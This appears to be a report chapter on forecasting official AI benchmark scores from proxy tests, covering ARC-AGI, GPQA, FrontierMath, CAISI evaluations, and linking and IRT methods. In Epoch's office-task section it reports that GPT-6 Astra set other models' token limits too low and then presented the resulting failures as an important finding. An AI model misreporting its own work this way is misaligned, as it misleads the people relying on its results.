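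Early results fitted that description. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 4.9 percent on the public games and 1.4 percent on the semi-private ones, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games with the official harness, and its official score was 7.8 percent.

For agents that people build specially for these games, the public score is almost no help in predicting the hidden score. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a self-reported public score of 100 percent from July 29, 2026. Five days earlier, the best official score was 30.2 percent, which ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports for that model. These scores come from different systems, so the difference between them doesn't measure the gap between public and hidden scores. But the leaderboard gives no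 indication of how the 100 percent agent would do on hidden games.

*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) presents its near-perfect results only as proof that its agents have exhausted the public set, and notes that the two OpenAI models used to get them were released after the games became public. One winner of an interim prize in the 2026 competition told ARC Prize that checks on the public games had not reliably predicted results on the competition leaderboard.

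### Which set is harder now?

In June 2026, ARC Prize still explained Opus 4.8's gap by noting that it had designed the public games to be easier. But in late November, its *Official Testing Policy* said the public games were harder than the semi-private ones and told entrants to expect a higher score on the semi-private set.

The change must have come between those dates, but ARC Prize doesn't explain it in the policy or in its posts on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. It also hasn't released the data that would settle the matter. It publishes human results only for the public games, and the Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3* page notes that models' results on the hidden games appear only as totals.

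Both descriptions could be true because models have improved. When models could barely play, their scores depended on how many games had an easy start. Now the best models finish nearly every game, so their scores depend on the few hardest ones. A set can have many easy games and a few very hard ones. In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, all ten people who tried the public game r11l finished it, while only 2 of 14 finished bp35 and 2 of 12 finished sp80. A model that scored zero on those last two games and 100 percent on the other 23 public games would get 92 percent. If it failed only one of the 55 semi-private games, it would get 98 percent there. This explanation is a guess, and the new wording could also reflect a change of harness or a different analysis.

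Whatever the reason, a developer that learned in June to forecast its hidden score by subtracting from its public score would now be adjusting in the wrong direction.

### A harness tuned on three games

Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses for three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. A team at Duke University built one that let the model run Python code to search the record of its past moves. With this harness, the model solved all three games in about as many moves as people need.

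On a variant of the game tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 percent without the harness and 97.1 percent with it. On the game bp35, it scored 0 percent with or without it. The foundation calls this clear evidence that gains on games the designers have seen don't carry over to unseen ones.

That claim is too strong, because neither tr87 nor bp35 was among the three games the team had tuned for. The harness carried over almost perfectly to one of these unseen games and failed on the other, which is also hard for people. The Duke team's entry on the community leaderboard, an agent that, like the harness, searches its game logs with Python, scored 50.2 percent on the whole public set of 25 games. If that is essentially the same harness, it was about half as successful on the full set as on the three games.

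That gap is still huge for anyone who had used the three games as a proxy. It also shows how noisy a small set of games can be. If every game scores close to either 0 or 100 percent and the average is 50, the margin of error with 25 games is about 20 points either way. With three games, the margin is so wide that the score is nearly useless as a forecast.

### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

The largest known difference in ARC-AGI-3 scores comes from changing the harness while keeping the games the same. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports how the model, released in September, scored on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's models, and it lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes in its visible replies. The provider's harness uses OpenAI's own features to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one move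 to the next and to condense long histories instead of cutting them off.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

ARC Prize's summary compares the best score from each harness, 62.7 percent with the standard one and 99.9 percent with the provider's. Those scores come from different effort settings, and at equal effort the smallest difference is 35.9 points. The effort setting barely affects the score with the provider's harness but changes it by up to 45 points with the standard one.

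OpenAI had already found the same effect on the public games. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent when the company switched on retained reasoning and condensed histories. The harness change raised the score by 25 points, while the same model's scores on the public and semi-private games differed by 5.5 points.

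The choice of official score is partly a matter of policy. Chollet, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, considers general settings fair if every customer can use them and nobody developed them for the test, but rules out harnesses that contain knowledge about the test. ARC Prize now reports both scores with labels, but the scores sometimes appear without them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives 99.9 percent as the model's score, and the summary table on ARC Prize's *Results* page lists 99.95 percent for the GPT-6 family without naming a harness.

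If OpenAI had run Astra with its own harness on a perfect copy of the semi-private games, it would have predicted a score of about 99 percent, but the official score with the standard harness would have been 62.7 percent. The gap comes from the harness, so better questions would not have closed it. A developer has to know which harness the official tester will use and keep checking, because testers change them. For example, before testing Opus 4.8, ARC Prize rewrote its prompt to tell models explicitly that their notes would carry over to the next turn. It did not retest the six models it had tested earlier.

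### The rule for "good agreement"

ARC Prize accepts a new semi-private score from an outside submission only if it is in "good agreement" with the public score. The allowed difference varies by version. The last column of the table gives the largest difference that chance would normally produce for a system whose true accuracy is 75 percent on both sets.

| Version | Public tasks | Semi-private tasks | Expected higher score | Allowed difference | Chance alone |
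|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 400 | 100 | Public | 10 points | 9.5 points |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 120 | 120 | Neither | 3 points | 11.0 points |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 25 | 55 | Semi-private | 15 points | Up to 20.5 points |

The 10-point limit looks sensible. Of the five systems in the 2024 table, it would have rejected only icecuber.

The 3-point limit looks much too strict. If the two ARC-AGI-2 sets were independent random draws, a system with 75 percent accuracy would get scores within 3 points of each other only about 41 percent of the time, so the rule would reject more than half of honest entries. Matching the sets by difficulty reduces the role of chance, but probably not enough to justify the limit. Land's gap of 3.2 points is just outside the limit, yet ARC Prize verified the score in February 2026, so it either had a different rule then or doesn't apply this one strictly.

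A limit in points is also too lenient when scores are low. Opus 4.8's public score on ARC-AGI-3 was more than three times its semi-private score, but the difference was only 3.5 points.

ARC Prize also tracks the gap between public and semi-private scores over time to see whether its hidden tasks have leaked. Exposure should inflate mainly the public scores. If semi-private tasks leak to the companies that build the models, the semi-private scores rise too and the gap shrinks. ARC Prize therefore treats a narrowing gap as a possible warning sign, although a small gap is usually taken as evidence that a proxy is reliable.

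A shrinking gap is an ambiguous sign of a leak, because gaps in percentage points also shrink near the top of the scale, as they did on CIFAR-10. If a hidden set is harder by 0.3 on the probit scale, as the ARC-AGI-1 set seems to be, a model that scores 50 percent on the public tasks would score 38 percent on the hidden ones, a gap of 12 points. A model that scores 98 percent on the public tasks would score 96 on the hidden ones, a gap of only 2 points, without any leak. The best models now score 98.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1's semi-private tasks, so hardly any gap can remain there. Tracking the gap on the probit scale would remove this effect, but with 100 tasks and scores this high, one or two answers would decide the result.

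For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize now expects the semi-private score to be higher than the public score. A leak would raise the semi-private score further, so the warning sign would have to be a wider difference between the two scores instead of a narrower one.

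## Developers' own scores compared with outside evaluators' scores

ARC Prize ran both of GPT-6 Astra's tests itself, so it could tell that the harness caused the difference in scores. More often, a developer publishes one score, an outside evaluator later publishes another, and readers have to work out why the scores differ. The reason is easiest to find when both parties used the same questions.

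### GPQA: the same questions run twice

GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The questions are public, so any developer can run the test. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, compared eight published scores with its own results, using the best model it had tested from each developer.

| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Difference | Epoch's standard error |
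|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

Mistral had not published a GPQA score, so Epoch used one from another evaluator that Mistral endorsed. The other seven scores are the developers' own.

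Epoch divided each difference by its standard error and found that none was statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The smallest p-value was 0.32, for Llama and Mistral, whose differences were exactly one standard error. Epoch concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. It also found no sign that developers had raised their scores by sampling many answers to each question and submitting the most common one.

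This test could have caught only a large overstatement, because a developer's score had to exceed Epoch's by 4 to 6 points, depending on the model, to count as significantly higher. That threshold may be too high, since part of Epoch's standard error seems to reflect luck in the choice of questions, which cancels out when both parties use the same ones. But the test also ignores random error in the developer's score, which lowers the threshold. Six of the seven developers' own scores were higher than Epoch's. If higher and lower were equally likely, six or more would be higher about 6 percent of the time, so the developers may have a slight advantage, perhaps because they know which settings suit their models.

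Even so, the seven scores differ from Epoch's by only 1.2 points on average. The choice of evaluator apparently matters little on a multiple-choice test with public questions. Exposure to those questions could still have raised both sets of scores equally.

### FrontierMath: 25 percent or 10 percent

Developers' and outside evaluators' scores can differ much more on a test where the model can run code and reason at length. FrontierMath is Epoch's set of original mathematics problems, which typically take a specialist hours. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25 percent of them. Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025 and found that it solved about 10 percent.

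By then, people already had reason to be suspicious of OpenAI's score. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned and owned the 300 problems at the core of the test. OpenAI had the problems and solutions for all but a holdout set of 50, for which it would get only the problems. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that an AI company was paying for them.

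In the discussion of *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on the problems. It also described the holdout set as unseen by OpenAI, a stronger claim than Epoch made in its own clarification. The set was not yet finished. OpenAI denied using FrontierMath to guide the development of o3.

A developer can keep a promise not to train on the problems and still reuse them adaptively, for example by using the solutions to choose between checkpoints or improve the harness.

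But OpenAI's access to the solutions is a poor explanation for the drop in o3's score from 25 to 10 percent. OpenAI also had the solutions to most of the problems Epoch used, so if o3 had learned them, Epoch's score should have been too high as well. Access could explain the drop only if it helped the December version of o3, or its harness, in a way that it didn't help the released model.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three other possible explanations for differences between Epoch's results and OpenAI's. OpenAI may have used a better harness or let the model compute for longer, and it tested on an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290.

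The choice of problems can't explain the whole gap if the 180 were among the 300 that Epoch later divided into 290 private problems and 10 public ones. A score of 10 percent on the private problems means o3 solved about 29. Even if OpenAI's set included all 29 and all 10 public problems, and o3 solved all the public ones too, it would have solved 39 of 180, or 22 percent. A more realistic overlap would give a much lower figure.

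Computing time is a more convincing explanation. When OpenAI announced the score, it said it had used aggressive computing settings for the test. Epoch limited how many tokens a model could use per problem. It raised this limit tenfold in November 2025, to a million tokens, because models were reaching it more and more often. The limit in April must therefore have been about 100,000. ARC Prize, which had tested the December version of o3, also reported that the released version was a different model.

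These explanations are compatible, and nobody has published a test that changes one factor at a time. Whatever the causes, having the right questions is not enough for a developer to predict an outside score. OpenAI had most of the official questions and answers, a far better proxy than most developers could hope for, and its figure was still 15 points above the one Epoch later published. GPT-6 Astra's two harnesses are another example.

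The 50-problem holdout set was meant to show whether having the solutions helped OpenAI, but it is too small to detect a modest gain. For a model that solves a quarter of the problems, chance alone can produce a gap of up to 13 points between its scores on the holdout problems and on the other 240 private ones. OpenAI could also have prepared for the holdout problems without the solutions, for example by having its own mathematicians solve them.

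### Errors in the official test

An outside evaluator's score isn't necessarily more accurate than the developer's. When Epoch tested Gemini 3 Pro, repeated server errors stopped the model from completing 10 of the 290 problems. Epoch marked those problems as wrong, so the model's score of 38 percent may be up to 3 points too low.

Errors in the problems themselves did more damage. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that it then corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, which together make up 42 percent of the test. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects Epoch's announcements, reports that scores rose while the ranking of models stayed broadly similar.

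Errors in the official answers also affect forecasts. Suppose a model can solve 60 percent of problems of a certain kind, but a quarter of the official answers are wrong. The model will score about 45 percent on the official test, and a proxy with correct answers will overestimate that score by 15 points. The developer may look for exposure or a bad harness when the official test is at fault. If the owner later fixes the test, any correction the developer has learned from earlier models will be wrong.

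The corrected test may not be useful for much longer. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 98 percent on Tier 4, the hardest part.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro: two months behind or eight

In the comparisons so far, developers and outside evaluators used the same test or parts of it. When they use different tests meant to measure the same ability, they can disagree even if every score is correct.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. DeepSeek's own results suggested that the model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months earlier. CAISI (2026) concluded from its own tests that the model was closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

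CAISI calculated each model's overall level with a simple form of item response theory, in which the chance of solving a task depends only on the difference between the model's ability and the task's difficulty. It put the results on a scale like the Elo ratings used in chess. Each 200-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about three.

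DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points, Opus 4.6 scored 999, and GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, scored 1,260. These scores imply that on a task DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 percent.

The table shows the percentage scores behind these ratings. PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, tests whether models can rewrite command-line programs in another programming language.

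| Test | Ability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96 | 94 | 99 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 32 | 46 | 71 |
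| PortBench | Software | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | Abstract reasoning | 46 | 63 | 79 |

In CAISI's measurements, DeepSeek's model averages 87.8 percent on the first six tests and Opus 4.6 averages 87.2, which supports DeepSeek's claim that the two are about equal. On the last three tests, DeepSeek's model averages 41 percent and Opus 4.6 averages 56. Almost all of the difference between the two-month and eight-month estimates comes from whether an evaluator includes tests like the last three.

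CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA-Diamond score to check that it was running the model correctly. The match makes false reporting a less likely explanation, but one reproduced score on a multiple-choice test doesn't confirm DeepSeek's scores on agent tests, where the harness matters more. CAISI notes that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, harness and token budgets.

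Having seen the public questions probably doesn't fully explain why DeepSeek's model does worse on hidden ones. CAISI classes the hacking test as public, yet DeepSeek's model trails Opus 4.6 by 14 points there, almost as much as on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. All three tests are hard. Opus 4.6 scored between 46 and 63 percent on them, which leaves plenty of room for models to differ. On the three mathematics tests, every model in the table scored above 90 percent, so even a large difference in ability would barely show.

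The size of Opus 4.6's lead also depends on how the tests are weighted. CAISI weights its five domains equally, so ARC-AGI-2, the only abstract reasoning test in the table, counts three times as much as each of the three mathematics tests. By a rough calculation from the percentages above, Opus 4.6 leads by 7.7 points if the domains are weighted equally and by 4.8 if the tests are. Both weightings are reasonable, and neither causes DeepSeek's model to look weaker on PortBench.

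A developer that relied on the first six tests would have expected its model to match Opus 4.6 on the others. It would have overestimated the model's scores by 16 points on PortBench and 17 points on ARC-AGI-2.

### Can outsiders trust a private suite?

DeepSeek could object that nobody outside CAISI can check PortBench, so the questions might be faulty, or CAISI might have included the test because Chinese models do badly on it. The suspicion is understandable given how the US government has presented such results. In NIST's September 2025 announcement of an earlier evaluation, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the Commerce Secretary said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous.

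CAISI says it committed to its overall set of benchmarks in advance and did not choose them based on the results. If so, it can't have run 20 tests and kept the nine that made DeepSeek's model look worst. But CAISI had already tested earlier DeepSeek models, so it could still have favored the kinds of task they were bad at when it fixed the list. Outsiders also have to take CAISI's word for when it fixed the list. CAISI could make its claim easier to check by publishing a dated list of tests before a model comes out, with a digital fingerprint of each private question set so that any later change could be detected.

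DeepSeek's model trails Opus 4.6 by about as much on ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-2 as on PortBench, and ARC Prize has no part in this dispute. This makes it less likely that CAISI designed PortBench to produce a particular result, though the two tests measure different abilities and could show similar gaps for different reasons.

DeepSeek's choice of which results to publish deserves at least as much suspicion. A developer usually has its results before it makes that choice, and it benefits if the model looks good. Even if each published score is accurate, together they can make the model look better than it is.

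### GLM-5.2: a similar pattern with a public exception

CAISI's next evaluation of a leading Chinese model had a similar result. The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and placed its coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at similar token usage. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was about six months older.

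CAISI again reproduced the developer's score on GPQA-Diamond, and also on AIME 2026, a mathematics test. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 scored about the same on GPQA-Diamond, with 91.4 and 90.9 percent. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7 percent, a difference of more than three standard errors. GLM-5.2's PortBench score was also well below the 60 percent that Opus 4.6 had reached in the DeepSeek evaluation.

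But GLM-5.2 also fell behind on a public coding test, scoring 75.3 percent on SWE-Bench Verified compared with 87.1 percent for Opus 4.8. Exposure to public questions should have raised its score there, so hidden questions alone can't explain why CAISI's view of its coding differs from Z.ai's. The way each set token budgets may also have contributed. Z.ai compared models at similar token use, while CAISI set the same maximum for every model, and token use could vary up to that limit. A model that benefits more from extra tokens would look better under CAISI's method.

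GLM-5.2's mathematics scores show how sensitive even simple tests can be to the prompt. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that tells the model to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. Scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. An outside evaluator that had written its own prompt might have reported a gap between its scores and the developer's, and attributed it to the model's earlier exposure to the test questions.

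The two evaluations also differ in their benchmarks, which bears on CAISI's promise of a fixed suite. The results table for GLM-5.2 omits ARC-AGI-2 and adds ExploitBench, a public test of how far a model can get in attacking known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. New tests are necessary as models improve, and CAISI may have chosen both lists before it saw any results. But a developer that had built a proxy for the April suite would have been preparing for a partly different test by July.

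### Epoch's own office work as a test

Outside evaluators can also disagree with their own benchmarks. In October 2026, Epoch published the results of testing AI models on some of its staff's regular tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the first round covered six models and 11 tasks.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) score a model's work by the share of items on a grading list that it satisfies. The items are the standards Epoch applies to its employees, and 100 percent means that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65 percent each. Epoch would still have rejected or sent back their work on every task, so the score doesn't mean they could do 65 percent of the work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment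 on other models and set their token limit so low that 22 percent of the runs gave no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models.

The two leaders were also close on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Lee gives scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. So in October, the index would have predicted the result on office tasks well.

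The October results suggested that models with equal index scores do equally good work, but by November this no longer held for the next pair of models from the same two companies. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on six models, including that pair. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on the index. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task.

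One reason may be that an index can give two models the same total for different strengths. Lee's separate software engineering index scored Fable 5.1 at 167 and GPT-6 Astra at 164, while GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics. These two strengths matter to different degrees in an office task that requires little mathematics but a lot of judgment. Hong and colleagues also found that models did better at clearly defined tasks than at open-ended ones, and most benchmarks need clearly defined tasks because software has to grade the answers.

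With only 11 tasks, chance could account for some of the 17 points. If the difference between the two models typically varied by 25 points from task to task, a 17-point lead would be barely significant. Epoch's staff graded the work by hand against their own organization's standards, and another employer might prefer different work.

Other outside tests differ on which of the two models is better. Artificial Analysis (2026), in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second to Fable 5.2 on its own index. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance, but judge it bad at software engineering. OpenAI would therefore need a separate forecast for each test, and a proxy that predicted one well could rank the two models in the wrong order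 on another.

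## Methods for converting a proxy score into a forecast of the official score

Most methods for forecasting an official score from a proxy score use earlier models' results on both tests. These methods tend to fail when the new model works differently from the earlier ones.

### Linking two tests

Exam boards write new questions every year and want a given score to mean the same thing each time. They do this by linking, or converting scores on one test to the scale of another. Suppose a developer's earlier models averaged 70 percent on the proxy, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and 62 percent on the official test, with a standard deviation of 15. A new model scores 80 percent on the proxy. The three common kinds of linking would convert this score as follows.

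- Mean linking shifts every score by the same amount. The earlier models lost 8 points on average, so the forecast is 72.
- Linear linking also matches the spread. The new model is one standard deviation above the proxy average, so the forecast is one standard deviation above the official average, or 77.
- Equipercentile linking matches ranks. If 85 percent of the earlier models scored below 80 on the proxy, the forecast is the official score that 85 percent of them fell below. This can follow a curved relationship, but it takes many models and can't place one that beats them all.

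Linking scores from two tests requires something that stays the same across both. If this year's students average 5 points less than last year's, the questions may be harder or the students weaker, and we can't tell which from the averages alone. One solution is to include some of the same questions, called anchor questions, in both tests. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) recommends this for AI leaderboards. It notes that the two versions of Hugging Face's leaderboard are not comparable, although one test, Big Bench, overlaps enough that it might be used to link them.

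The other solution is to give both tests to the same test-takers. This is hard to arrange with students but easy with models, which don't get tired or remember the first test. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses models this way to put separate groups of questions on one scale. The method also suits developers, because they rarely have official questions that both tests could share but can run their proxy on old models whose official scores are known.

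*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) estimates that detecting a 10 percent departure from a link between two tests would take about 23 to 31 systems scored on both tests. Only six systems connected the general-knowledge test MMLU to its successor, MMLU-Pro. The paper also examined two versions of Time Horizon, a measure of how long a task a model can complete. A constant shift on a logarithmic scale did not convert one version into the other well, even though both come from the same AI evaluation organization, METR.

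Even mean linking helps a lot when the two tests are closely matched. For MCP-Atlas, this meant subtracting the average gap from the public scores, which removed more than half of the error on the models used to calculate that gap.

### Regression on earlier models

Regression fits the line through the earlier models' scores that minimizes the squared errors in the official score. Its slope is the linear linking slope multiplied by the correlation between the two tests, so it pulls forecasts toward the average. This is sensible for forecasting because an unusually high proxy score is probably partly due to luck.

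Regression also gives a prediction interval. For a new model with proxy score x₀ and forecast ŷ, the interval is

ŷ ± t·s·√(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

where n is the number of earlier models, x̄ is their average proxy score, and s is the typical distance of their official scores from the line. The multiplier t depends on n and on the chosen probability. The last term under the root makes the interval wider for a model whose proxy score is far from the earlier ones.

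The 2024 ARC-AGI-1 scores from ARC Prize make a good test case. Suppose we want to forecast the semi-private score of Ryan Greenblatt's system from its public score of 42 percent. The other four systems in the table scored 39, 21, 9 and 8 percent on the public tasks and 17, 14, 5 and 4.5 percent, respectively, on the semi-private ones.

1. The averages are 19.25 for the public scores and 10.125 for the semi-private ones.
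2. For each system, multiply its distance from the public average by its distance from the semi-private average. These products add up to 258.4. The squared distances from the public average add up to 624.75. Dividing the first sum by the second gives a slope of 0.414.
3. The line has to pass through both averages, so its intercept is 10.125 − 0.414 × 19.25 = 2.16.
4. The forecast is 2.16 + 0.414 × 42, or about 19.5 percent.
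5. The squared distances of the four systems from the line add up to 13.3. Dividing by n − 2 = 2 and taking the root gives s = 2.58.
6. The root in the interval formula comes to 1.44, and t is 4.30 for a 95 percent interval with four systems. The margin is 4.30 × 2.58 × 1.44 = 16 points.

The interval therefore runs from 3.5 to 35.5 percent. Greenblatt's system scored 43.

The interval formula assumes that the new system comes from the same population as the earlier ones, but Greenblatt's system didn't. It used a language model to write and refine programs, which none of the four earlier systems did, so their results couldn't show how that approach would perform on hidden tasks.

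The fit also depends heavily on icecuber, the only one of the four with a public score anywhere near 42. Without it, the same calculation gives a forecast of 29.5. Other ways of converting the four systems' scores give other answers:

| Method | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Mean linking | 32.9 | −10.1 |
| Linear linking | 20.1 | −22.9 |
| Regression on percentages | 19.5 | −23.5 |
| Regression on the probit scale | 20.7 | −22.3 |

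Mean linking came closest, but by luck. It assumes that every system loses the same number of points, and these four lost between 3.5 and 22. The forecast in the probit row is almost the same as the one from percentages, but its 95 percent interval, 5 to 49 percent, includes the true score. With four systems, whether the interval includes the true score depends on the choice of scale.

Forecasts improve with more systems and a wider spread of scores. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) includes a later table with six other systems, two of which scored above Greenblatt's on both sets. A line fitted to those six systems forecasts 34.2 percent for Greenblatt's system, with an interval from 22.6 to 45.7 percent, which contains the official score of 43 percent. Nobody could have made this forecast at the time, though, because it uses later results.

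A developer can avoid hindsight by forecasting each earlier model's official score using only the models released before it, and recording the errors. Conformal prediction turns these errors into an interval without assuming they follow a bell curve. With nine past errors, the forecast plus or minus the largest error is a 90 percent interval. A 95 percent interval takes at least 19 errors. This still assumes that the next model is no more unusual than the earlier ones were. The errors also have to come from models that played no part in the fit, because a good fit may not carry over to new data. The substitute tests that language models built for SWE-bench matched the known models well during construction but did badly on fresh answers.

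### Item response theory

Linking and regression use only total scores. Item response theory (IRT) uses the answers to individual questions. In its simplest form, the one-parameter model, the probability of a correct answer is

P = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. If they are equal, the model succeeds half the time. If θ is 1 higher than b, it succeeds 73 percent of the time, and if θ is 1 lower, 27 percent.

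Only the difference between ability and difficulty, θ − b, matters, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty changes nothing. The zero point of the scale is therefore arbitrary, and two tests analyzed separately have different zero points. Anchor questions, which appear on both tests, give them a common zero point. In a hypothetical example, the owner of an official test lets a developer add three official questions to the developer's proxy.

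1. The developer estimates the difficulty of all its proxy questions, including the three anchors, from earlier models' answers. The anchors come out at −0.5, 0.2 and 0.9.
2. The owner does the same for the official test, where the anchors come out at 0.1, 0.8 and 1.5. Each is 0.6 higher, so the developer adds 0.6 to convert abilities to the official scale.
3. A new model gets 70 percent on a proxy whose questions are divided equally among difficulties −1, 0 and 1. That corresponds to an ability of about 1.0, or 1.6 on the official scale.
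4. The official questions are divided equally among difficulties 0.6, 1.6 and 2.6. The formula gives success rates of 73, 50 and 27 percent on them, so the forecast is 50 percent.

The developer doesn't need to see the other official questions, but the owner must share the anchors and the distribution of difficulties, and few owners of secret tests publish either. If the developer has only official totals for earlier models, IRT adds little to a regression on the logit scale, which is nearly the same as the probit scale.

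IRT also needs many models to have answered the same questions. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tested IRT on 93 models that had each answered a different small selection of questions. With eight questions per task, IRT's forecasts of full scores were off by 34 points on average, compared with 9 for the plain percentage of correct answers.

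The formula can also give a wrong forecast when a new model fails questions for reasons unrelated to ability. Suppose a safety filter makes the model refuse every chemistry question, and it answers 80 percent of all other questions correctly. If chemistry makes up 10 percent of the proxy and 40 percent of an equally hard official test, the model scores 72 percent on the proxy and 48 percent on the official test. The one-parameter model would represent the refusals as slightly lower ability on all questions and forecast an official score of about 72 percent.

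A test question shows differential item functioning (DIF) if it is unusually hard or easy for one group of equally able test-takers. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) looks for DIF between families of language models and scores the models on questions that show little of it. It chooses the questions using models from half the companies and then scores the other half's models, so no company's results affect which questions its own models are scored on. A developer could screen its anchors this way. It should also compare the new model's success on each type of proxy question with what the formula predicts, which would have exposed the chemistry refusals. Neither check would detect a failure that only the official questions trigger.

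### Prediction from other benchmarks

A developer without a dedicated proxy can use the model's scores on public benchmarks to forecast the official score. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* describes BenchPress, a method that takes a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks with 23.3 percent of the cells filled and predicts a score for every empty cell.

1. Convert each percentage score s to ln(s/(100 − s)), so that the scale no longer bunches up near 0 and 100.
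2. Rescale each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
3. Predict each score as the overall average, plus an adjustment for the model, plus an adjustment for the benchmark, plus a term for how well the two match. This last term describes each model and each benchmark with just two numbers.
4. Reverse the first two steps to get a percentage.

Suppose a model is 1.0 standard deviations better than average overall, and its strength in coding adds another 0.2 on a coding benchmark. If the benchmark's average is 50 percent and its standard deviation is 0.8 on the transformed scale, the forecast is 72 percent. Without the coding term, it would be 69 percent.

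When the researchers hid half of each model's scores, the median error was 4.6 points. They also ran a more realistic test on 27 models, predicting each model's scores using only models released earlier and a few of its own known scores. The median error in this test was 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

Those last figures look better than they should because the researchers counted each known score as a prediction with zero error. If a model has 30 scores and ten are known, a third of the errors are automatically zero. The median error over all 30 is therefore about the 25th percentile of the errors on the 20 scores the method had to predict.

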